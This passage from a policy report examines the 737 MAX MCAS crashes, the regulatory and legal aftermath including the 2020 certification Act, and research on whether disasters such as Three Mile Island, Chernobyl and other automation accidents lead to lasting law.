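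The last step did the most damage. Suppose a sensor is stuck at a high reading and the pilot, after each activation, moves the stabiliser back by c degrees. After n activations, the stabiliser has moved towards nose-down by

n × (2.5 − c)

A pilot who reverses the whole movement every time can hold the aircraft level indefinitely, but reversing only 1.5 degrees leaves the trim one degree further nose-down after each cycle. Four such cycles use up most of the nose-down travel available. At that point, pulling the column all the way back may not raise the nose.

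An earlier version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and it needed a second signal, from an accelerometer, before it acted. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for a second signal, so a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS.

The aircraft had two flight-control computers, each connected to the sensor on its own side. Code7700, a technical website for pilots, explains that the computers took turns controlling the pitch, and that Boeing's design did not let either computer use the other's data, though each could get it. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed the fault on both flights.

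### How the design passed certification

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes that Congress encouraged this. By the end of the MAX programme, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing, including work on the system that contained MCAS.

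Certification engineers rank possible failures by the harm they would do. A "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. FAA guidance also said no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. If it had rated the failure as catastrophic, relying on one sensor would have been unacceptable.

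The rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing followed FAA guidance that they would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and it did not test repeated false activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the Indonesian investigators. Boeing had evidence that pilots might take longer. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic.

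Pilots were also expected to respond to a system they had not been told about. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots moving from the previous 737 took a short computer course, with no simulator session. Boeing reasoned that a false activation would look like a runaway stabiliser, a fault every 737 pilot learns to deal with by cutting electric power to the tail. But MCAS stopped and started instead of running continuously like an ordinary runaway, and the false sensor reading set off several other warnings at the same time.

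Investigators found that Boeing had not told key FAA staff about the 2016 redesign before the agency set training requirements, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). FAA test pilots did know that MCAS operated at low speed, so the agency's own communication was also at fault.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a second-hand sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

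A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit suggested cutting the power to the stabiliser, and the crew flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. Pilots could therefore overcome MCAS, but this crew had an extra person to think about the problem. The airline let the aircraft fly again the next morning.

In its final report in October 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee blamed a combination of nine factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) summarises them as mechanical and design problems and a lack of proper pilot training. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard the victims' families, gives a much narrower explanation. It attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS and leaves out the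 single sensor and the repeated activations.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By then pilots had instructions for dealing with MCAS, and this crew did cut power to the stabiliser. But they were flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel almost impossible to turn. They restored power, MCAS activated again, and they could not pull out of the dive.

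Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and an electrical fault that they traced to the factory. The NTSB, which took part in the investigation, thought a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. The two sides also disagreed about whether a better crew could have survived, but both accepted that MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a false reading.

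### Whether MCAS made a decision

*Moral Machines* predicted a catastrophe caused by a computer system that makes a decision without human oversight. MCAS was very simple control software. It moved a motor when a number exceeded a threshold and two other conditions held. It did not learn or compare alternatives. Code7700 calls the computers that ran it little more than a digital autopilot, and notes that older aircraft have long had devices that sense a high angle of attack and push the nose down.

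On a strict reading, then, only the pilots made decisions on board, since an engineer in Seattle had decided years earlier how the tail would move. But this reading also rules out the sell program in the flash crash, which followed a fixed rule about trading volume, and leaves only the Uber car, which classified objects and predicted their paths. Wallach and Allen clearly meant to include simpler software, since they used the 2003 blackout as an example.

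The oversight half of the phrase is harder to apply to these crashes. Two pilots were at the controls and could interrupt MCAS with a thumb switch, so humans supervised it in the legal and physical sense, but the Lion Air crew did not know about the system. It seems more accurate to say that oversight failed than that there was none. The crashes still qualify as automation accidents, since MCAS moved the tail dozens of times without anyone's approval. They are weaker evidence of how legislators would react to a machine that people believed had chosen to do harm.

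### The grounding

The first crash drew a surprisingly mild response. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a false sensor reading to the flight manual, and Boeing began work on new software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, assuming that pilots now knew what to do.

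After the second crash, foreign regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China and Indonesia grounded it on 11 March, the day after the crash, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. Regulators normally defer to the country where the manufacturer is based, and on 11 March the FAA was still telling them that the MAX was airworthy. Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft on the morning of 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA grounded it that afternoon, making the United States the last major aviation country to act.

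The US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to use both sensors. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the software now acts only when the sensors agree, activates once per event, and never moves the tail so far that a pilot can't overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots flew the MAX again, which was the expense Boeing had worked hardest to avoid.

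These were thorough repairs to one aircraft model. European regulators did their own review and waited until January 2021 to let the MAX fly again, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

### The investigations and the 2020 Act

Several inquiries ran while the aircraft was grounded, including one by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for how several alerts at once can slow pilots down. Majority staff in the House of Representatives ran the longest inquiry, which took 18 months. Their report blamed faulty assumptions by engineers and a lack of transparency by managers, and found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final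 Committee Report* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors the report named.

Congress turned the findings into law fairly quickly. The House passed a bill by voice vote in November 2020. *House Report 116-579*, the committee's report on the bill, gives its purpose as reforming how the FAA certifies aircraft. After negotiations with the Senate, Congress included the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in a large year-end spending bill, which President Trump signed on 27 December 2020, 658 days after the second crash.

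| Subject | What the Act requires | Specific to automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can work the controls without a pilot's command | Largely |
| Delegation | The FAA must check assumptions about human reactions before it lets a manufacturer approve a critical design feature | Partly |
| Safety assessments | Manufacturers must use realistic assumptions about how pilots respond to failures | Partly |
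| Crew alerting | New airliner designs must have alerts that help pilots tell urgent problems from minor ones | Partly |
| Manufacturer's staff | The FAA must approve the employees who act on its behalf | No |
| Safety management | Manufacturers must have a formal system for finding and reducing risks | No |
| Whistleblowers | Manufacturers may not punish employees who report safety problems | No |

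The disclosure section comes closest to a rule on automation. It applies to any system that commands a safety-critical function without the crew asking for it, which describes MCAS almost exactly but also covers future software. A manufacturer that quadrupled the power of such a system without disclosing it would now be violating a specific duty.

The Act's sections on human reactions address a common mistake in automation. Designers assume that a person will step in when the machine fails, but do not give that person the information or time to do so. Uber made this mistake in Tempe. The Act forbids airliner manufacturers from relying on that assumption without checking it, but does not affect carmakers.

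The Act also reversed policy on delegation. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, President Trump had signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. Without the crashes, Congress would almost certainly not have tightened delegation two years later. Other parts of the Act drew on ideas that predated the crashes. An FAA advisory committee had recommended changes to the rule on safety assessments in about 2002, and the FAA had been considering safety management systems for manufacturers for years.

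### The alerting deadline

The crew-alerting requirement was the first part of the Act to weaken. On both flights, the false reading set off messages about airspeed and altitude and a stall warning that noisily shook the control column. A modern alerting system sorts such warnings by urgency. The 737 has a much older system because each new version inherited the previous version's approval. The Act gave Boeing two years, until 27 December 2022, to finish certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest models. After that date, the FAA could no longer approve a design without the modern system.

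Boeing missed the deadline and asked Congress for relief. Its best argument was that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX might be confused if one had a completely different set of warnings. Some of the victims' families thought Congress was rewarding the company for being late. Congress waived the deadline for the two models on 29 December 2022, but in return it required changes to every MAX, including those already flying, which the original Act had not done.

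The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes the two changes. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other flight data. This gives the computers a third value to compare with the two sensors, so they can usually work out which value is wrong instead of only detecting that one is. The other is a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the company's engineers met for about four hours a day for six months to design the package.

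Congress therefore gave up a general standard on two models and got a narrower repair on the whole fleet. That may well be better for someone flying on a MAX in 2030. The timetable was much less strict, because both new deadlines depended on when the FAA certified the MAX 10, which it did on 20 October 2026 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). New aircraft must have the changes from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

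### Carrying out the rest of the Act

The FAA was slow to write the rules that the Act called for. In April 2024, more than five years after the crashes, it required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems. That August it issued the rule on safety assessments, which made explicit the requirement that no single fault in an airliner's systems be able to cause a catastrophe. Both rules apply to the whole industry.

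In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and made 53 recommendations. Some employees who did certification work for the FAA still worried about retaliation if they raised problems. That is discouraging three years after a law intended to protect them, although the panel relied on interviews and surveys, so it couldn't easily tell whether things had been worse before.

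The aircraft that the FAA later approved provide better evidence. In its statement on the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) reports that the agency itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. The FAA certified the aircraft on 3 August 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) attributes the delay to technical problems as well as closer scrutiny, so not all of it reflects the strength of the new law. According to Ryan, the MAX 10 is the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements.

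Congress also renewed parts of the Act in May 2024, in a section of the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024*. Legislators have shown little interest in undoing the earlier Act, apart from the alerting deadline.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Several people had minor injuries, and nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to make a repair and closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. No software was involved, so this was a manufacturing failure rather than an automation accident.

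The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It let them fly again after inspections later that month, but capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. In an audit over the following weeks, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. Boeing also withdrew a request to certify the MAX 7 with an engine anti-ice system that could overheat, and had to redesign the system. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers, and criticised the FAA for not dealing with repeated problems in the factory's record-keeping.

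The FAA loosened its controls in the autumn of 2025. In September it let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for new aircraft, a job the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019. Boeing and the FAA now did this in alternate weeks. In October the FAA raised the production limit to 42 a month. Its inspectors remained in the factories, and the agency confirmed in August 2026 that they would stay. In July 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a shareholder class action against Boeing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court dismissed a separate shareholder suit against the company's directors and officers.

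The 2020 Act deals mainly with the approval of designs, so the missing bolts are not evidence that its rules on automation had failed. But the episode suggests that the crashes had made the FAA quicker to ground aircraft. It left the MAX in service after 189 people died in 2018, but grounded the MAX 9 within a day in 2024 although everyone had survived. The FAA's embarrassment in March 2019 seems to be the main reason for the difference, though the cause was also much easier to see in 2024 because there was a hole in the side of the aircraft.

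### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing on 7 January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. On the same day, it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with its terms. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Most of that was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of those killed, and $243.6 million was a fine.

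The door plug blew out two days before the three-year agreement was due to end. In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December because it gave the court too little say over the independent monitor who would oversee the company and made diversity a consideration in choosing that monitor.

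The case never reached trial. On 29 May 2025, under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. The company would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the families, and would hire its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. According to Fortune (2025), the department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it further punishment. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He had once written that Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history, but he found that the government had not acted in bad faith, and he had little power under the law to refuse.

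Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit rejected their appeal on 31 March 2026. It held that the 2021 agreement no longer bound anyone and so could not be challenged, and that the department had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their objection premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

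No individual went to prison. Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged over the crashes, stood trial for fraud in March 2022, and the jury acquitted him within hours. Boeing acknowledged fault most plainly in civil court. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, describes Naoise Connolly Ryan hearing the company accept full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian crash that killed her husband.

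Prosecutors charged Boeing over what it had told its regulator, not over the design of MCAS. Even a conviction would have placed no new duty on Airbus or any other manufacturer.

### Why this response was the largest

The obvious explanation is that the crashes killed 346 people, while one person died in Tempe and none in the flash crash. Passengers also have no control over an airliner's software, and the victims' relatives lobbied with unusual persistence, attending hearings and meeting legislators for years.

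But deaths alone do not explain the timing, because the first crash killed more people than the second, with the same software and the same regulator, and led only to extra pages in a manual. After the second crash there was a pattern, which made it much less convincing to blame pilot error or bad maintenance at one airline. Foreign regulators also responded differently, and once most of the world had grounded the MAX, the FAA had to explain why Americans should keep flying on it.

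The cause of the MAX crashes was easier to understand than the causes in the other cases. Economists still disagreed about the flash crash years later, and the NTSB listed a distracted driver first among the causes of the Tempe crash. In the MAX crashes, a specific piece of software, MCAS, had relied on one sensor, and Boeing had kept it out of the manual. Legislators could explain this briefly and write a disclosure rule to address it.

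Aviation also had a regulator that must approve each design before it can be sold. The FAA could ground the aircraft with one order and refuse to release it until Boeing had made changes. This gave Boeing a reason to co-operate, and it kept the problem in the news for 20 months, which gave Congress time to act. By contrast, nobody had to approve Uber's software before the company used it on Arizona roads. The door-plug episode supports this explanation, since the FAA used the same powers just as forcefully when nobody had died.

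Three cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most, because the MAX crashes had all of them. The most informative comparison is between the first crash and the second. It suggests that a large death toll and a strong regulator are not enough when officials can still treat the accident as a one-off.

### Aviation safety or automation

Congress arguably repaired aircraft certification without regulating automation at all. Most of the Act concerns who checks a manufacturer's work. The House report blamed production pressure, concealment and weak oversight, which could have let through a defective fuel pump as easily as defective software. Legislators did not ask whether carmakers, hospitals or railways also relied on people to correct failures in automated systems that those people had never been told about. Congress passed no general statute on automation afterward, nor did it pass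 the self-driving car legislation it was considering during the same years.

That argument is right about what Congress thought it was doing, but it understates some of the provisions. The Act requires disclosure of every system that can work an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and it bans approval of a critical design before someone has checked how people will react when the design fails. Both are rules about automation, whatever the Act's title. The response therefore counts as sweeping by the definition used here, though only within one industry, where a single US company builds large airliners.

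| Measure | Adopted | Who had to comply | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual instructions | 9 days after the first crash | US operators of the MAX | Replaced |
| Grounding | 3 days after the second | US operators of the MAX | Replaced in November 2020 |
| 2020 Act | 658 days after the second | All makers of airliners seeking US approval | In force, alerting deadline weakened |
| Boeing prosecution | 669 days after the second | Boeing | Dismissed |
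| Sensor and alert changes to the MAX | December 2022 | Boeing and US operators of the MAX | In force, due 2027 and 2029 |
| Safety management and assessment rules | 2024 | Aircraft manufacturers | In force |

The response to the 737 MAX crashes scores higher than the other two on instrument because it includes a statute. Narrow measures came quickly, but broad ones took much longer. The fairest score for prior agenda is "some". On duration, the industry-wide rules have lasted better than the penalties for Boeing. The charge against Boeing has been dismissed and the limit on its production has been loosened, while the disclosure and delegation requirements are still in force almost six years after Congress passed them.

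The response was small compared with the one to 9/11. The 2020 Act took more than 14 times as long to become law as the Patriot Act had. The later Act created no new agency and left the FAA in charge of the system that had failed.

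## How often disasters produce lasting law

Three accidents are too few to show how often disasters lead to regulation. Political scientists and economists have studied larger samples, mostly of oil spills, nuclear accidents, shootings and natural disasters. Nobody seems to have assembled a comparable sample of automation accidents, so these studies only indicate what usually happens after disasters in general.

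### How a disaster is supposed to become law

Most of these studies start from Kingdon's account of how issues reach Congress. Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people try to get officials to notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When a policy window opens, people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to join the three streams. A disaster mainly affects the problem stream, so the theory predicts little new law when nobody has a solution ready or the party in power opposes it.

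In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded how many people each event killed, how much property it damaged and how many people it might reasonably affect, then looked for changes in attention, usually over the following two years. He was measuring effects on the agenda, which is much easier to change than the law.

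Birkland also looked at who testified before Congress. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified more often than before and oil companies less often. When the companies did testify, they preferred to talk about oil spills in general. The nuclear industry was much keener to discuss the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because the accident had done no visible damage and the industry could argue that the backup systems had worked.

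Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that a disaster often makes it less clear what went wrong and so widens the debate. Birkland had originally expected the opposite. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents and schools. Congress adopted harsher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few responses it had the power and the votes to adopt. After 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act before any commission had investigated the attacks.

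On this revised view, a disaster can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it may change nothing. Opponents can often prevent change just by waiting until attention fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer. The CFTC's failed rule on automated trading, proposed five years after the flash crash, fits that description well.

Kingdon also thought disasters close together have a greater effect, because a single one might be a fluke. When he interviewed transport specialists over several years, they brought up air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within nine months of each other. The two 737 MAX crashes, less than five months apart, had much the same effect.

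### Congress after five environmental disasters

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn (2007) tested whether disasters change how individual members of the House of Representatives vote. The study covered five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State (1978), Three Mile Island (1979), the gas leak at Bhopal in India (1984), Chernobyl (1986) and the Exxon Valdez spill. Kahn used 380 House votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had selected as important. Fifteen of these votes came soon after one of the disasters and dealt with the same subject.

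In simplified form, Kahn's model is

P(pro-environment vote) = M + Y + B × D + other factors

M is the member's usual tendency to vote for environmental bills, and Y allows for differences between years. D is 1 for a bill linked to a recent disaster and 0 for any other. B therefore measures how much more likely the same member was to support a disaster bill than other environmental bills that year.

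Kahn estimated B at minus 5.4 percentage points, though it should be positive if disasters win votes. Members were also more likely to miss a vote on a disaster bill, by 2.1 percentage points over a usual absence rate of 9.8 percent, perhaps because some wanted to avoid offending either industry or the voters.

The result was probably negative because environmentalists in Congress proposed stricter bills after a disaster. Sponsors of disaster bills took the pro-environment side in about 73 percent of their votes, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's record, using votes up to 1998, the effect shrank almost to zero. Kahn could not directly measure how strict each bill was, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

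The effect on support for bills also varied widely among the five disasters. Members were 15 points more likely to support bills linked to Love Canal but 27 points less likely to support those linked to Chernobyl. In 1975, before both nuclear accidents, the House voted on a proposal to raise nuclear operators' liability for accidents. It voted on a similar proposal in 1987, after both. Among members who voted both times, 25 switched from support to opposition and only five switched the other way.

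Disasters can still produce law. The League's scorecard leaves out most votes on which nearly everyone agreed, such as a 350 to 10 vote after Three Mile Island to spend another $5 million on training nuclear inspectors. Major statutes also followed three of the five disasters. Congress created the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste in 1980, and required factories to publish their chemical emissions in 1986, after Bhopal. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 512 days after the Exxon Valdez spill, having been deadlocked on the subject since 1975.

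By 2000 the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion on Superfund, whereas its division for the emissions register had a budget of $6.6 million in 2004. Kahn says the difference arose partly because of the number of sites and partly because many had no owner left to fine, so the government had to clean them up itself. A regulator can do a lot with fines and disclosure when the companies are few and identifiable, as in aircraft manufacturing.

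### What studies of famous disasters leave out

Kahn deliberately chose disasters that had become national sensations, and did not try to explain why they had become so. A 1986 chemical spill at Basel killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but received relatively little coverage. Leaving out such cases can badly distort an estimate of how often disasters lead to law.

Suppose a country has 100 serious accidents and ten of them lead to a major law. People remember all ten, partly because each law keeps its accident in the news, but they remember only ten of the other 90. A researcher who studies the 20 remembered accidents will find that half of them produced a law, although the true rate is one in ten.

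The same problem limits *Policy Shock* (2017), a volume with ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Its editors, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), explain in the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they picked cases in which regulation typically did change because they wanted to know how it changes. The cases are good evidence of the range of responses, from measures that merely disguise inaction to new agencies and stricter standards, but they provide almost no evidence of how often each occurs. The editors also name exceptions in both directions: Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps led to little new regulation, and Congress created its 1990 programme against acid rain without a crisis.

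A better design compares places that had a disaster with places that did not. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) does this for the 50 US states. The data cover 1990 to 2014 and include more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 laws, according to Poliquin. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced 15 percent more firearm bills, but the researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions. The number of laws that loosened restrictions doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature.

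Gun policy is unusually partisan in the United States, so the second finding may not apply to software or aircraft. The first finding is more general, and is a good reason to be careful with news reports that count bills. Someone who had counted only bills after the shootings would have concluded that states were tightening gun laws.

The largest sample covers natural disasters. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning systems. They compared the change in average scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the floods, storms and other disasters of the first period. They measured the number and severity of events against each country's own long-term average to allow for countries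 that are always prone to disasters.

Most countries reported improvement, but those that had suffered unusually many or severe disasters improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Nohrstedt and colleagues highlight Chile and Japan, two rich countries with similarly heavy losses by their own standards. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, while Japan's barely moved.

This is the best evidence against a simple rule that disasters produce reform, because the sample includes disasters that few foreigners remember. It is weaker evidence about accidents caused by machines, because governments scored themselves, one important new law might barely change an average of 22 scores, and storms don't involve a manufacturer that legislators could regulate.

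### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped and the accident killed nobody, but about 140,000 people left the area. In response, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors compare plants with one another and press the worst performers to improve.

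Other governments studied the accident and some changed their own rules, but they signed no treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency revised its voluntary standards and in 1982 began sending safety reviewers to plants that invited them.

The accident's effect on nuclear power in the United States is also easy to exaggerate. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) points out that before the accident, safety regulation was increasing and utilities had cancelled many planned reactors. Birkland cites research that dates the collapse of nuclear power's political support to as early as 1974.

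The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, 153 days after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two treaties. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other deals with emergency assistance. Diplomats could work quickly because the IAEA already had lawyers, nuclear engineers and voluntary guidelines on both subjects, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

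These treaties are binding but narrow. They would have required the Soviet Union to tell Sweden about Chernobyl sooner, but they set no standards for reactor safety. Countries did not adopt a treaty on that until 1994.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Researchers on AI governance have compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19 to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. They identify five conditions that make one more likely:

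1. An international body with relevant expertise already exists.
2. The cause is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political interests point the same way.
5. A workable solution is available.

Chernobyl met all five. Three Mile Island did not meet the third, and it also exposed no obvious gap in international law, since the United States could fix its own reactors. The Fukushima accident of 2011 is harder to explain. It had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA still existed and the cause was well understood, yet IAEA members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that most of the harm stayed in Japan. Another is that the treaties on notification and assistance were already in place, which left less to agree on.

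COVID-19 met the first and third conditions but not the second, because governments disputed where the virus came from. Rivalry between the United States and China hindered the fourth. Members of the World Health Organization still adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation and without the United States, but it has no strong means of enforcement. This suggests that a disputed cause and poor relations delay and weaken an agreement but do not prevent one.

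The result also depends on what counts as an agreement. Within two years of the SARS outbreak of 2003, countries revised the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state. The researchers treat that as a change within an existing framework, not a new treaty, but it was a substantial response by the definition of a binding rule used here.

The ozone case is weaker evidence for warning shots than it first appears. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty, among the results of the discovery of the ozone hole, but the convention dates from March 1985, two months before British scientists published their findings on the hole. Governments had already agreed to co-operate by then. The discovery helped them agree on limits for the chemicals responsible in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which built on the convention.

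Five conditions are hard to test on four main cases, especially since the researchers chose cases that people in AI governance often mention. Almost any outcome will fit some combination of the conditions. The fourth condition is nearly circular, because the usual evidence that governments' interests were aligned is that they signed something. The first and last conditions hold up best, since one can check before a disaster whether an institution and a draft exist.

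### More accidents involving automation

The three main cases are also a small part of the record on automation. Five other accidents are close enough to the definition to be worth comparing, although some may not meet it.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working, so its operators did not realise that power lines were failing after touching trees. Automatic relays then disconnected lines and power stations across the region within minutes. The relays mostly protected equipment as intended, but together they spread the blackout.

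A US-Canadian task force recommended making the industry's voluntary reliability standards compulsory, and Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005, 725 days after the blackout. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. They cover automatic relays, tree trimming and operator training. The Senate had passed a similar measure in 2000, after blackouts in the western states, but it never became law. The 2005 act predated *Moral Machines* and was one of the broadest laws passed in response to any accident discussed here.

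The collision of two Washington Metro trains on 22 June 2009 is a clearer example of an automation accident. A faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, and the automatic control system signaled the train behind it to proceed at full speed. The operator braked too late, and nine people died, including her. Metro switched to manual driving and did not resume automatic operation on that line until December 2024.

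Federal law barred the Federal Transit Administration from setting safety standards for urban railways until 6 July 2012, when Congress gave it that power, 1,110 days after the crash. The Obama administration had asked for the change in December 2009. The agency's new powers cover every kind of safety problem on public transport, so only part of the law concerns automation.

In the same law, Congress told NHTSA to examine whether car electronics needed safety standards. This was one of the few legislative results of the scandal over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The scandal became national news after four people died in a runaway Lexus near San Diego in August 2009. The immediate cause of that crash was a floor mat that trapped the accelerator, but many people suspected the throttle software. NASA engineers examined the software for NHTSA and reported in 2011 that they had found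 no electronic fault that explained the cases, but in 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed the software for a fatal crash.

Toyota recalled millions of cars and in 2014 agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case over misleading the public. As with Boeing, the largest penalty was for what the company had said, and it set no design standard for its competitors. Congress considered a bill in 2010 to require brakes that override the accelerator but did not pass it, and NHTSA proposed such a rule in 2012 but never adopted it.

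The South African gun accident of 2007 was probably not caused by automation, since the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. It led to no international rules on autonomous weapons. Formal UN discussions of such weapons began only in 2014, after a campaign based mainly on fears about future machines.

Campaigners have sometimes won new laws without an accident. Renic, a peace researcher, describes how the Red Cross helped secure a ban on blinding laser weapons in the 1990s by comparing them with the gas that blinded soldiers in the First World War. He calls this "borrowed shock". He also warns that exaggeration can discredit a campaign, citing talk of a "Cyber 9-11" as an example.

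On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike staff had released the update after an automatic check wrongly passed it, and customers' computers installed it automatically. A House subcommittee questioned a company executive that September. Congress passed no law in response, even though a single file had disrupted several industries at once, close to the kind of cascade that Wallach and Allen imagined.

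### The rail crash that made automation compulsory

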